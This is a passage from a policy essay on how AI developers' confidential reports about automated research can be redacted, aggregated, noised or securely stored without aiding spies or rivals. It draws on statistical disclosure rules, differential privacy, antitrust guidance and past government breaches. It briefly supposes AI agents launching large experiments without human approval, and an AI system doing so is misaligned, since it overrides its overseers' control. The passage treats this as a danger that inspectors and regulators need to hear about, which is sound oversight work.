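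Keeping the unredacted originals discourages abuse of redactions only if someone is likely to read them. The developer could promise that an auditor will review every redaction after two years and recommend which ones to lift. Many research secrets would have lost most of their value by then, but the developer would still be embarrassed by the release of anything it had redacted to protect its reputation.

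New York and Illinois also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A redaction that left the public text misleading might break this rule. The rule would rarely apply to a speed-up figure, which is not usually a statement about catastrophic risk. New York's penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, which a company that spends billions on compute can easily afford.

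Review by a third party is the strongest remedy, because the reviewer can compare the public text with the full one and say whether the difference matters. A single sentence may be enough, but it is useful only if the reviewer is free to say the opposite, as METR was in two cases. In November, METR said that the public version of Anthropic's August report understated the acceleration, which warned readers without revealing what was missing. METR also reassured readers of its earlier study of four companies by saying that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions except where noted.

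The developer should not decide alone whether such a review happens. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has some independent oversight of the company, could request an outside review of the August report but had not done so. A fixed yearly review would be harder to skip in a bad year.

### A channel for each item

The developer should give each recipient the least detailed version of each item that lets them do their job. When reading sensitive evidence on the premises is enough, the developer should offer that instead of sending them a copy. The table applies this to the invented quarterly report.

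| Item | Public report | Confidential copy | Read on the premises only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of research led by AI | 30%, with a definition of "leads" | Auditor: results by broad type of task | Samples of the graded work records |
| Speed-up figure | 1.5, with the method of estimation | Auditor: the calculation and survey answers, without names | Evidence about what caused the speed-up |
| Research compute | Training 60%, experiments 25%, internal agents 15%, and the ratio of internal agent use to customer use | Government body: yearly spending on internal agents | The split between pre-training and reinforcement learning |
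| Team | "Research tooling, about 200 staff" | Government body: exact headcounts, with numbers in place of team names | What the team of 12 works on |
| Technique | Most of the gain came from better use of AI, not more chips | None | The full paragraph |

With exact headcounts, the government body can see that "team 7" has grown from 12 people to 40 and ask the auditor why. Someone who stole the list would learn that one team was growing quickly but not what it did. They could also use the spending figure to work out the developer's total research compute, since internal agents account for 15% of it, but outsiders can already estimate that total fairly well.

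Nobody outside the company gets a copy of the paragraph on the technique, because no overseer needs one to judge how far research has been automated. The inspector can read it, check that the technique does what the company claims, and report any danger the technique creates. For example, if the technique let AI agents start large experiments without human approval, the government should learn this straight away, and the inspector could explain it without describing how the agents choose their experiments.

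## Whether industry-wide figures hide the individual developer

Under the plan, the invented developer reports its spending on internal agents to a government body, which keeps the figure from the public. The government could add up the figures from several developers and publish only the total, called an aggregate. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop confidential reporting, "potentially in the form of industry-wide aggregates". They name four promising candidates: AI use in high-stakes decisions, AI subversion incidents, the distribution of computing power, and computing's share of research spending.

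A total for thousands of farms reveals almost nothing about one farm. Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, so an industry-wide total may allow re-identification, which means using other knowledge to work out one developer's figure from the total. In an invented example, five developers report annual spending on internal agents of $4 billion, $3 billion, $1.5 billion, $1 billion and $0.5 billion, and the $3 billion is the invented developer's. When the government publishes the total of $10 billion, the invented developer subtracts its own spending and learns that its four rivals spend a combined $7 billion. A spy who has stolen the invented developer's figure can do the same subtraction, so a break-in at the least secure developer also reveals the combined spending of the other four.

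Some outsiders know more than one developer's figure. A cloud company that rents chips to three of the developers, for example, has a good idea of how much computing power each one uses. Developers also publish figures themselves, which weakens the protection an aggregate gives their rivals. If three of the five published their spending, each of the remaining two could calculate the other's exactly from the total, and if four published, anyone could calculate the fifth's.

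### The tests statistical agencies use

Official statisticians have the same problem when they publish, for example, the total turnover of the mining companies in a region that has only two. *Magnitude tabular data*, a chapter of a European handbook on protecting statistics, describes three common tests for deciding whether to withhold a total.

| Test | Withhold the total if | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
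| Minimum count | Fewer than a set number of companies contribute, usually three | Ignores how large each company is |
| Dominance rule | The largest one or two companies make up more than a set percentage of the total | With one company, ignores what the second-largest knows |
| p-percent rule | The total minus the two largest values is less than p% of the largest | Allows for little prior knowledge of the smaller companies |

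The usual minimum is three companies, because if there were only two, each could subtract its own figure from the total and get the other's. If an agency thinks someone may know three of the figures, such as a financial adviser with three clients, it needs at least five companies. According to the handbook, there is little point in going much higher, since an agency can rarely tell how many figures an outsider already has. In its example, 99 of 100 companies are listed on the stock market and have to publish the data themselves, so anyone can work out the hundredth company's figure. A government that deals with five AI developers could find out how many figures outsiders already have by reading what each developer has published.

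The dominance rule catches totals that consist mostly of one company. *Current Federal Statistical Agency Practices*, a chapter of a 2005 US government manual, describes the version used by the Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service. Each total needed at least three reports, and every company had to account for less than 60% of it unless that company gave written permission. A total for three AI developers that spend 50, 45 and 5 would pass both tests. But the second-largest could subtract its own 45 from the total of 100 and learn that the largest spends at most 55, only 10% above the true figure.

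The p-percent rule is designed to prevent this. The second-largest company can estimate the largest most closely, because it can subtract more than anyone else. After the subtraction, only the smaller companies' figures stand between it and the answer:

withhold the total if: total − largest − second-largest < p% of the largest

Agencies keep their value of p secret. The table uses 15, as Statistics Canada's *A layered perturbation method for the protection of tabular outputs* did in a study.

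| Spending | Total minus the two largest | 15% of the largest | Result | What the second-largest learns about the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 45, 5 | 5 | 7.5 | Withhold | At most 55, or 10% too high |
| 40, 30, 15, 10, 5 | 30 | 6 | Publish | At most 70, or 75% too high |

The five-company total passes easily, but only if the invented developer knows little about its smaller rivals. If it can estimate the three smallest companies' combined figure of 30 to within 20%, its error is at most 6, so it can place the largest developer between 34 and 46, within 15% of the true figure of 40.

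*Methods for Tabular Data*, another chapter of the US manual, describes a stricter test for this situation, the pq rule. The agency also sets a second number, q, for how closely companies can already estimate each other's figures. It withholds the total if the smaller companies' figures add up to less than p/q times the largest. With p at 15 and q at 20, the limit is 0.75 × 40 = 30. The three smallest companies' figures add up to exactly 30, so the total just passes, but it would fail if rivals knew slightly more.

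AI developers may know about that much. Analysts can estimate OpenAI's total computing capacity to within about 30%. If the invented developer's estimates of its three smaller rivals were all 30% too high, it would misjudge the largest by 9, or 22.5%. If the three errors were independent, they would partly cancel, typically leaving an error of about 5.6, or 14%. Outsiders know less about spending on agents than about total capacity, but if a developer publishes the share of its compute that goes to agents, they can estimate that spending from its total capacity.

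These tests were designed for sums of money or output, and some measures of automated research need extra care. If five developers report that AI leads an average of 95% of their research, none can be below 75%, because the average would then be under 95% even if the other four were at 100%. A published total of zero subversion incidents reveals that every developer reported none. If the total is one, the developer that had the incident can infer that its rivals reported none. Any total is also meaningless if the developers define the measure differently, a problem that already makes individual developers hard to compare.

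### How agencies handle concentrated industries

Withholding a figure does little to protect it if readers can recover it by subtraction. *Magnitude tabular data* gives the example of a sector that produces 56,600 million euros and has three subsectors. The agency withholds one subsector's figure and publishes the other two, 47,600 and 8,002, so anyone can calculate that the missing figure is 998. To prevent this, agencies withhold a second subsector's figure or merge categories, as the invented developer does with its training lines. A government that published one total for all five AI developers and another for the four based in the United States would reveal the fifth developer's figure in the same way.

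Agencies also combine a company's branches into one contributor before applying the tests. Otherwise a total might seem to have three contributors when two of them belong to the same owner. The same precaution would apply to AI developers under common ownership.

When few companies make up an industry, a statistical agency can ask them to sign waivers permitting publication. According to *Current Federal Statistical Agency Practices*, the National Agricultural Statistics Service accepted waivers for its regular crop and livestock estimates if publication was in the industry's interest. Every company at risk of disclosure had to agree, could withdraw its consent, and had to renew it every five years. The service did not accept waivers for its Census of Agriculture. The Bureau of Economic Analysis accepted them only very rarely in its surveys of foreign investment and trade.

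Permission from the largest company may not be enough. If only the largest developer agrees in the case of 50, 45 and 5, it can subtract its 50 from the total and place the second-largest at no more than 50. That is about 11% above the true 45, so the total still fails when p is 15. If the two largest both agree, the government can publish, because neither of them alone could closely estimate the third developer's 5 from the total. One reluctant company can therefore block the statistic, which gives developers some power to prevent unwelcome findings.

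European trade statistics, by contrast, protect only the companies that ask. *Magnitude tabular data* explains that the normal tests would have hidden a very large part of these detailed tables and that there had been no serious complaints for a long time. AI developers would probably all ask for protection, so the government would still have the same five companies to protect. But each company would first have to decide that the figure matters, whereas under a general rule the government might withhold figures that nobody minds revealing.

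### Subtraction over time

An industry total that conceals each company's spending in one quarter may reveal one company's spending in the next. Suppose four developers spend a total of 90, and the total rises to 125 when a fifth joins. If outsiders think the original four's combined spending grew by between 5% and 15%, those four now spend between 94.5 and 103.5, which leaves between 21.5 and 30.5 for the newcomer.

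A member of the original group can estimate the newcomer's spending more precisely because it knows its own growth. If it spent 40 of the 90 and now spends 44, only the growth of the other three is uncertain. Their 50 has grown to between 52.5 and 57.5, so the newcomer spent between 23.5 and 28.5. A spy who has stolen this member's figures can make the same calculation.

The government could avoid the problem by publishing only the growth of companies that reported in both quarters. It would also have to stop publishing the total, because a reader who knew that the original four had grown by exactly 10% could work out that they now spend 99 and the newcomer 26. Alternatively, it could wait until there were two newcomers and add both to the total at the same time. Outsiders would then learn only the newcomers' combined spending, though each newcomer could still subtract its own figure to find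 the other's.

The same risk arises when a developer leaves the group, merges with another or corrects an old report. If the government revises last quarter's total from 100 to 96 just after one developer admits to a mistake, anyone can work out the size of the error. The National Agricultural Statistics Service asked its statisticians to keep the pattern of withheld figures consistent over time. A figure withheld this year is easy to recover if next year's publication gives both the new figure and the percentage change.

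### Adding noise to the total

Instead of withholding a total, the government can change it by a random amount, known as noise. Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for how much noise to add. It limits how much any one company's data can change the probability of any published result. A method meets the standard if the following holds for any two sets of reports, D and D′, that differ in only one company's figure, and for any group of possible results, S:

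probability that the result from D is in S ≤ e^ε × probability that the result from D′ is in S

The parameter ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. With ε at 1, changing one company's report can make a result at most e (about 2.7) times as likely. This limit holds even against someone who knows every other company's figure, so no one has to guess what rivals know.

Suppose the government wants to publish the average share of research that AI leads at five developers. Each share is between 0 and 1, so one developer can move the average by at most one-fifth. The usual method draws noise from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and becomes less likely in both directions. Its standard deviation, a measure of the typical size of the noise, is:

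standard deviation = √2 ÷ (number of companies × ε)

With five companies and ε at 1, the standard deviation of the noise is about 28 percentage points. If the true average is 30%, the published figure would be more than 10 points off about 61% of the time and below zero about one time in nine. The noise would hide a rise from 30% to 40% between quarters. With 100 companies, the standard deviation is about 1.4 points, and the same rise would be easy to see.

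The noise has to be this large because a rival could know four of the five developers' shares. It could then estimate the fifth by multiplying the published average by five and subtracting the four it knows. Multiplying also increases the noise fivefold, to a standard deviation of about 141 points, so the rival would learn almost nothing about the fifth developer.

The government could choose a larger ε to get a more accurate average. With ε at 10, the standard deviation falls to 2.8 points, but one developer's report could then make a result up to about 22,000 times as likely, which is hardly any protection. Repeated publication also weakens the protection. Four quarterly figures with ε at 1 have a combined ε of up to 4, and keeping the year's total at 1 would require a standard deviation of 113 points each quarter. Differential privacy can protect statistics about a developer's thousands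 of employees, but it leaves almost no useful information in an average of five companies.

Some agencies add less noise and accept a weaker guarantee. The Economic Research Service and the National Agricultural Statistics Service randomly altered individual farm records before an online tool built tables from them, and kept the details of the noise secret. If the government randomly raised or lowered each AI developer's spending figure by 10% before adding up the 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5, the total of 100 would typically be off by about 5, so readers could still see a rise to 125. The noise would also blur a rival's estimate of the largest developer's spending by about 13%. The government should keep each developer's adjustment the same every quarter, because readers could average out fresh noise. But this method gives no guarantee against someone who knows most of the figures or discovers the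 adjustments.

### Adding up figures nobody else can read

The government could also calculate a total without collecting the developers' figures. Secure multi-party computation methods let several parties compute a result from their combined data while each keeps its own data hidden. In a simple version, the invented developer splits its 30 into three random-looking numbers that add up to 30, such as 812, −455 and −327. It sends one to each of three computers run by separate organisations. The other four developers do the same.

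Each computer adds up the five numbers it received and announces only the sum. The three sums add up to 100, the total for the industry. A thief who broke into one computer would find only random-looking numbers. In real systems the numbers wrap around after a fixed maximum, like hours on a clock, so nobody can learn anything about the original figure from one number alone. The method fails if all three organisations combine what they hold, so they should be independent and unlikely to cooperate against the developers. They could be, for example, a government agency, a university and an organisation the developers choose.

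The Boston Women's Workforce Council used a related method to study the gender pay gap. Employers did not want to share their payroll data, so researchers at Boston University built a website that hid each employer's figures behind random numbers before the data left the employer's computers. The university held the hidden figures, and the council held the random numbers in encrypted form. The two organisations could remove the random numbers only from the totals. In 2016, 69 employers with more than 110,000 staff took part, which shows that the method works for organisations without specialists in cryptography.

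A study with 69 employers also avoids the main problem with five AI developers. The method hides the inputs, but when there are few participants, one can still estimate another's input from the published result. If three developers spend 50, 45 and 5, the second-largest can subtract its own 45 from the total of 100 and get 55, which is close to the largest developer's 50. The computers can apply the p-percent rule or add noise before they release anything, but the same limits apply.

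Removing the central store of raw figures protects against a break-in at the government body. It also prevents officials from asking why one developer's spending has doubled, or noticing that another entered millions instead of billions. An auditor could catch most mistakes and false entries by checking each figure at the developer's premises before it is entered. But officials would still see only the total, which isn't enough if the purpose is to find the one company whose research has started to accelerate.

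### What antitrust law allows

Antitrust authorities worry about re-identification for a different reason. Competitors that can see each other's plans may compete less, even without an agreement. In 1996 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued guidance for health care saying they would normally not challenge surveys of prices and costs that met certain conditions. A third party had to run the survey, and the data had to be more than three months old. At least five companies had to contribute to each statistic, none could account for more than 25% of it, and it had to be impossible to identify any company's data from the results. Companies in other industries used these conditions as a rule of thumb.

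The five AI developers would not meet the guidance's conditions. Their spending of 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 passes the p-percent rule with p at 15, but two of them exceed the 25% limit. In any case, the DOJ and FTC withdrew the guidance in 2023. Their broader guidelines on cooperation between competitors, issued in 2000, lasted until December 2024. According to Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations* (2026), those guidelines offered a safe zone to competitors with a combined market share of up to 20%. That would be little help to companies that lead their market.

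In February 2026, the FTC and DOJ opened an inquiry into new guidance for business collaborations, including information and data sharing. Until they finish, they judge each case under general antitrust principles, according to National Law Review's *FTC and DOJ Launch Inquiry into Updating Antitrust Guidance for Business Collaborations* (2026). They were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In mid-November, contributors to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still debating whether existing law is clear enough for AI companies that cooperate on safety.

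The uncertainty matters because developers already face accusations of cooperating too closely. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) mentions a new lawsuit that alleges leading AI developers coordinated to slow technological progress. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has doubted the sincerity of AI companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions so they can agree to limit development. Another senior US official was more open, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, and said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them.

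Recent cases about pricing software also give developers a reason for caution. According to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), two US appeals courts focused on whether the software pooled competitors' non-public information. Britain's competition authority is investigating hotel chains suspected of sharing information through a data company, and European enforcers can act on an exchange of information without proving a formal agreement. These cases are about prices rather than average research spending, but a detailed, up-to-date average could show each developer that its rivals were slowing down and that it could safely do the same. An antitrust enforcer might call that coordination, even though people worried about the speed of AI research might welcome it.

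A developer would probably run less legal risk by reporting to a government under a law than by joining an exchange that the companies set up themselves. Getting every company to take part would also be easier. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) expect laboratories to be reluctant to share measures of automated research voluntarily, because of competition and possible damage to their reputations. They suggest agreements that the government helps to arrange, and standard formats that developers could start using now.

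### Vaguer figures and alerts

Publishing the exact total is risky, and adding heavy noise makes it useless, so the government could publish something less precise. The options below hide different information, and each gives up some of the warning that makes an aggregate worth publishing.

| What the government publishes | What it hides | What warning remains |
|---|---|---|
| A range, such as "total spending is between 75 and 125" | The exact total and small changes | Large rises, once the total leaves the range |
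| The direction of change, such as "spending rose" | The total and the size of the change | A trend, but not whether it is speeding up |
| One figure a year | The quarter in which a jump happened | Long trends, with up to a year's wait for a jump |
| A quarterly figure, six months late | Each developer's current position | The full trend, six months late |
| An alert when at least two developers pass a threshold | All figures, and which developers passed | One clear signal, if the threshold is well chosen |

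Reporting a range instead of an exact total solves most of the problem when three developers spend 50, 45 and 5. If the government reports only that the total is between 75 and 125, the second-largest developer can tell only that the largest spends no more than 80, which is 60% too high. A range gives less protection when the total has just moved into it. If spending has been growing slowly and the government moves from "75 to 125" to "125 to 175", readers can tell that the total is just above 125. The government should fix the ranges in advance, because a range drawn around each new total reveals roughly where the total is.

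Reporting only whether total spending rose or fell hides more, but companies can still learn from it. A developer whose own spending fell while the total rose can conclude that its rivals are spending more. Outsiders cannot tell whether the total rose by 1% or doubled, so a government that wants to warn people about rapid acceleration would have to add a category such as "rose by more than half".

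Longer reporting periods and delays work well for secrets that lose their value quickly, but they reduce warning more when research is accelerating. Sarma and colleagues argue that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI systems arrive in the late 2020s. If the pace of research doubled, a six-month delay would hide as much progress as a one-year delay did before.

The danger that worries policymakers most could begin at one company, and even with these changes, an average would hide which developer most needs attention. If AI's share of the work at one developer jumps from 30% to 80% while the other four stay the same, the average rises by 10 points, just as it would if all five had each risen by 10 points.

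An alert can reveal such a change. Sarma and colleagues give the example of an alert triggered when AI has substantially automated more than 50% of AI research, because forecasts that assume slow progress would then need revising. A public alert as soon as one developer passed 50% would give the earliest warning, but it might also identify the developer. Anthropic publishes the share of its research that Claude leads, so if its latest figure were 40%, readers could rule out Anthropic, leaving four candidates. If the government waited until two developers had passed 50%, each of them would learn that at least one rival had too, but outsiders would find it harder to tell which developers had.

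The government can act before a second developer passes the 50% threshold. Each developer could report to the government in confidence as soon as it passed, and the government could inform the public once a second one had done so. The government should also set a deadline for telling the public, since a second developer might be a year behind. A company might try to avoid the alert by reporting a figure just below the threshold, for example by classing some AI-led work as assisted. An auditor who had seen samples of the graded work records could catch this.

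The invented developer can contribute its agent spending to a yearly range if at least five developers take part and the government applies the pq rule with a realistic estimate of what rivals know. It can support the two-developer alert because it already plans to publish its own 30%. It should refuse to contribute its split between pre-training and reinforcement learning to any published aggregate of five companies. If a spy worked out the shift towards reinforcement learning, the chance of theft could triple, as in the earlier example, while the public would learn little from the combined figure about how far AI has taken over research.

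## Keeping mandated reports safe inside government

A government that publishes only an industry total or an alert usually still holds the individual reports behind it. Separate organisations could compute the total without collecting the reports in one place, but officials could not then question a developer about its figures. Officials who want to be able to do so must guard a collection that may be worth more to a spy than any single report in it.

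### What a spy gains from the whole collection

Suppose the government required full reports from five developers, each with 40 projects. A foreign intelligence service wants the single most valuable method held by any of them, and it can attack four projects with a 30% chance of success on each. If it picks at random from all 200 projects, its chance of getting the method is 0.6%.

If the service steals one developer's report, which attributes the largest gain to reinforcement learning, it can concentrate on that developer's eight reinforcement learning projects. But there is only one chance in five that this developer has the best method, so the service's overall chance is 3%. If it steals all five reports, it can see which developer sped up most and in which field. Assuming that developer has the best method, the chance rises to 15%. One report adds 2.4 percentage points, and all five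 add 14.4, six times as much.

These numbers are invented. The advantage shrinks if developers already publish comparable speed-up figures, because the service would then know which developer was ahead and would need only that developer's report.

A collection of reports also lets a spy compare companies' behaviour. If one developer moves chips into reinforcement learning, it may just have reached the next stage of training, but if three do so within six months, they have probably all found that it is worthwhile. A regulator that had every developer use the same form would make such comparisons easier, and a spy's software could read all the forms at once.

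Chan and colleagues want these standardised reports to cover how companies oversee their internal AI systems, where they use them in high-stakes decisions, and what incidents have occurred. Anyone who could compare the reports would see which developer monitors its agents least closely. A spy with access to them could therefore choose which company to target as well as which secret to steal.

Storing the reports in one place makes it more likely that all of them are stolen, even if the average number stolen stays the same. Suppose there are five reports, and each store has a 10% chance of a break-in. Thieves would get half a report on average whether the reports were stored together or separately. But they would get all five one time in ten from a shared store, compared with one time in 100,000 from five independent ones. A shared store would also attract more effort, so its chance of a break-in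 would probably be higher than 10%.

### Break-ins at government stores

In 2020, intruders broke into the systems of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) while it was assessing the first COVID-19 vaccines. EMA traced the breach to one IT application and found that the intruders had mainly sought data on COVID-19 medicines and vaccines. The agency told Pfizer, BioNTech and later Moderna that intruders had accessed evaluation documents, according to The Hill's *European agency says hackers leaked stolen COVID-19 vaccine data*. A single breach had therefore exposed the files of competing manufacturers. EMA confirmed that some of the companies' stolen documents had appeared on the internet.

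It is less clear who carried out the attack and how. According to Gizmodo, the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant cited unnamed sources who blamed two groups. Chinese spies reportedly got in through a German university in the first half of 2020. Russian intruders reportedly exploited flaws in EMA's two-step login later and had access for more than a month, but EMA's head had said that the attack lasted two weeks, according to SecurityWeek's *Cyberattack ‘Won’t Affect Vaccine Delivery Timeline’*. The Russian group seemed most interested in where Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine was going and in what quantities. If that is right, states can be as interested in a regulator's routine commercial data as in a vaccine's formula.

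The leak also included EMA's emails about its evaluations. The agency found that the individual emails were authentic, but that the perpetrators had combined material from different users and added titles in a way that could undermine trust in vaccines. Someone could manipulate an AI developer's confidential report in the same way, and the developer might have to publish the real one to correct the record.

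In January 2024, an intruder may have gained access to chemical plants' reports held by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises other agencies on protecting their computers. The plants used a CISA online tool to report their stocks of dangerous chemicals, their weaknesses and their security plans. The intruder installed a web shell, a program for sending commands to a machine from elsewhere, on a network device made by Ivanti. CISA (2024) told the plants that the intruder had used the web shell several times over two days. Its investigators found no sign that the intruder had got beyond the device or taken any data. CISA had encrypted all the information and kept the keys out of the intruder's reach.

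Cybersecurity Dive reports that CISA still could not rule out theft and notified organisations representing more than 100,000 people. The potential loss was large because the tool held submissions dating back to 2007. CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* says these might include the location of security features, the types of alarm, and the passport numbers of people who needed access to restricted areas. The programme covered about 3,300 high-risk plants, according to Bulk Transporter's *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire*. CISA's *Industry Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Resources* states that the programme's legal authority lapsed on 28 July 2023. When the intruder gained access six months later, CISA still held the plants' security plans but could no longer enforce them.

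In late 2024, intruders reached the US Treasury through BeyondTrust, a company that provided remote technical support to Treasury staff. They stole a key that protected the service. In a letter to the Senate, the US Treasury Department (2024) confirmed that they had used the key to enter staff workstations and open unclassified documents. It attributed the intrusion to a hacking group sponsored by the Chinese state. Bloomberg's *Computers of senior US Treasury leaders accessed in hack* (2025) cites an unnamed US official and another source as saying the intruders reached the machines of senior Treasury leaders.

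Press reports give more detail than the letter. American Banker describes a Treasury report, seen by Bloomberg, that found the breach involved more than 400 computers and more than 3,000 files, including material on investigations by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign investments for security risks. Three US officials confirmed that hackers had breached the committee's office, according to Lyngaas's *Chinese hackers breached US government office that assesses foreign investments*. There was no evidence of access to classified information, but officials worried that a spy could learn something useful by piecing the unclassified documents together. China denied involvement. In January 2025 the Treasury sanctioned Yin Kecheng, a hacker in Shanghai whom it linked to the intrusion and to China's Ministry of State Security, according to its announcement,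 *Treasury Sanctions Company Associated with Salt Typhoon* (2025).

The US federal courts keep sealed filings, which can include trade secrets, in an electronic case system. In August 2025 the courts' administrative office acknowledged sophisticated and persistent attacks on the system but did not say what the attackers had taken. Politico reported that the attacks might have exposed the identities of confidential informants, and The New York Times reported evidence that Russia was at least partly responsible. The courts tightened access to sensitive documents, and some judges ordered staff to keep sealed filings off the ordinary system. After an earlier compromise, the courts had decided in January 2021 to keep their most sensitive filings on paper or on a computer with no network connection, but this protected only the documents that someone had recognised as sensitive enough.

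### A store with a better record

These four cases provide little evidence of how often such stores fail, because agencies announce break-ins while years without one go unreported. US federal agencies reported 32,211 cyber incidents in the 2023 fiscal year, of which 11 were major, according to Government Executive's *Feds saw more cyberattacks but better detection last year, FISMA report says* (2024). Those counts are not enough to estimate the chance that a particular store will leak, because they do not show how many comparable stores exist or how many thefts went unnoticed.

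The inspectors who enforce the international ban on chemical weapons have a better record with industrial secrets. They visit ordinary chemical plants, whose owners worry that competitors will learn their processes. The treaty's confidentiality rules require inspectors to remove as little information from a plant as they can. Photographs and plans needed only for inspecting one plant can stay locked up there. Where possible, the organisation's central staff must store information in a form that does not directly identify the plant.

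There is no well-known case of a chemical company losing a trade secret through these inspections, although the organisation has faced both spying and leaks. In 2018 Dutch authorities expelled four Russian military intelligence officers after catching them with equipment for breaking into its wireless network. In 2020 an internal inquiry concluded that two former officials had breached confidentiality over an investigation in Syria. The lack of well-known trade secret losses may partly reflect luck or undetected theft, and most chemical plants probably have less to steal than a leading AI developer. Still, plans that stay at the plant can't be stolen by breaking into headquarters.

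### The bodies that will hold AI developers' reports

| Body | What developers provide | What is public about its security and staff |
|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, since January 2026 | The law limits access to staff who need the reports and requires protection against unauthorised access |
| New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services | Similar summaries, from January 2027 | It has no record yet, though the department already sets cybersecurity rules for banks and insurers |
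| EU AI Office | Technical documents on request, and safety reports from companies that signed the code of practice | The AI Act requires cybersecurity measures and deletion once officials no longer need the data; the office had more than 125 staff in 2025 |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Models for voluntary testing | Its current capacity falls well short of what outside groups recommend |

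An agency may have legal duties of this kind but be unable to carry them out. An outsider cannot tell from the duties alone who runs the servers, whether officials can save a report to a laptop, or how quickly anyone would notice an intruder. Keeping these security arrangements completely secret would be a poor defence, and developers can reasonably ask to see them before sending reports.

CAISI's role could grow quickly. According to IFP, the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would require developers to send confidential summaries of the risks from internal use to the Department of Commerce, which houses CAISI. Chinese hackers read the Commerce Secretary's email in 2023. Another bill would require reports about internal models that have shown, unprompted, an ability to materially speed up AI research. A spy would learn which company to attack first from even a one-line report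 of that kind.

IFP has recommended 184 staff for CAISI. Its argument for a larger budget is mostly about expertise, such as testing models and advising senior officials. Funding more people to read the reports without improving security would increase the risk of a leak.

In August 2026 the European Commission asked developers for details of their security practices, which officials need to judge whether a developer can protect a dangerous model. But a full answer would describe who can open the code repository, how the company looks for unusual traffic and which weaknesses remain, much as the chemical plants described their alarms. A thief with this information, like one with a list of AI permissions, would be more likely to succeed. The Commission could ask for a short written statement and send an inspector to read the rest.

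### Holding less information

The surest protection is for the government to collect less information. The hypothetical developer already plans to send the government body only its yearly spending on internal agents and the headcounts of unnamed teams. A thief who stole the same two items from all five developers would learn which one relies most on agents, but nothing about its methods.

Collecting little leaves officials without details they need when an unexpected question comes up. CISA had no authority to collect contact details for the people whose names plants submitted for terrorist vetting, so it could not warn them directly after the break-in. It had to ask the plants to pass the message on or supply the addresses. An agency that collects little should therefore have the power to ask for more, as long as it gives a reason for each request.

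The agency can also leave the detailed information with the developer. Chan and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider placing independent inspectors or auditors inside some AI companies, and point to America's nuclear and banking regulators as models. IFP proposes letting CAISI station its own staff at these companies. But inspectors who spend years inside a company may come to share its views, and the company might alter files between visits.

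A digital fingerprint can reveal such changes. The inspector runs the file through a standard program that produces a short string of characters, and takes only the string back to the office. If the developer later changes even one digit in the file, the program produces a different string. A thief who obtained the string could not use it to recover a long document, but if the file contained only a percentage, the thief could find it by fingerprinting every value from 0 to 100 and looking for a match. The developer should therefore add a long random number to short files before the inspector fingerprints them, and keep that number with the file.

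The agency can split the records it does hold between separate systems. If two systems each have a 10% chance of a break-in and the break-ins are independent, thieves have a 19% chance of reaching at least one system but only a 1% chance of reaching both. Separating company names from figures gives less protection than it seems to when there are only five companies, because a spy can recognise "developer 3" from its spending. Splitting by subject works better. One system could hold spending and another incidents, so that a thief who reached only one would not learn both which developer is ahead and how poorly it monitors its agents.

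The split between spending and incident information has to apply to officials' notes and emails as well. In the EMA leak, the perpetrators took screenshots from several mailboxes, and a stolen email that discussed both spending and incidents would expose both. Strict separation slows comparison, and an official who sees only one half may miss a warning that depends on both.

### Controlling access and setting deletion dates

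Each person who can open the reports adds to the chance of a leak. If that chance is 0.5% a year per person, the combined risk is about 5% a year with ten readers and 39% with 100. The 0.5% figure is invented, but the difference shows why an agency should give access to named individuals rather than a whole department. The drawback is that an official who would have understood a strange figure may never see it.

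Encryption protected CISA's files because the intruder had reached only a device at the edge of the system. It would have helped much less at the Treasury, where the intruder worked through staff computers that could open the documents. AI developers' reports should therefore stay on a separate system where officials can read them but not save or email them. This slows ordinary work, since officials must retype any figure they need for a calculation.

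The agency should also record each time someone opens a report. In its letter, the Treasury credits detailed logs with helping its investigators, and the agency can use a log to raise an alarm when one account opens all five developers' files in an evening. The log also needs protection, since it shows which developer the officials are worried about.

Deletion dates limit how much one break-in can expose. If five developers report every quarter, an agency receives 20 reports a year. After 16 years, about as long as CISA's chemical tool had been collecting submissions, it would hold 320 reports, compared with 40 under a two-year limit. But recent reports are worth more to a thief. If a report's value halves every year, the latest two years of reports make up about 75% of the full collection's value, so the limit would reduce the loss by only about a quarter.

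Deletion is more useful for facts that age slowly, such as names, passport numbers and unfixed weaknesses. It also matters when a programme ends, as the lapsed chemical programme shows, so a reporting law should specify what happens to the files if the law expires.

Investigators lose evidence when the agency deletes old reports. If they suspect in 2030 that a developer exaggerated its figures in 2027, they will need the original report. The agency could keep the fingerprint and require the developer to keep the file for longer. It could also keep yearly totals to track long-term trends, since a thief would learn much less from these than from the quarterly detail.

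### Classification, testing and warnings

Some documents may deserve the protection that governments give to military and intelligence secrets. The break-in at the Treasury, for example, apparently did not reach its classified files. A US agency could classify its own comparison of the five developers, because that document would contain the most useful conclusions of anything it holds, and leave the simpler reports unclassified.

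California and New York have no power to classify information. If the federal government classified the comparison, only people with a security clearance could read it, which would exclude many of the academics and engineers best able to find a mistake in it. An employee who told the public about a danger it described could face prosecution. Classification is therefore reasonable for a few pages about unusual breakthroughs or unfixed weaknesses, but not for a whole reporting system. If only a small circle can read the figures, policymakers lose the early warning they wanted from them.

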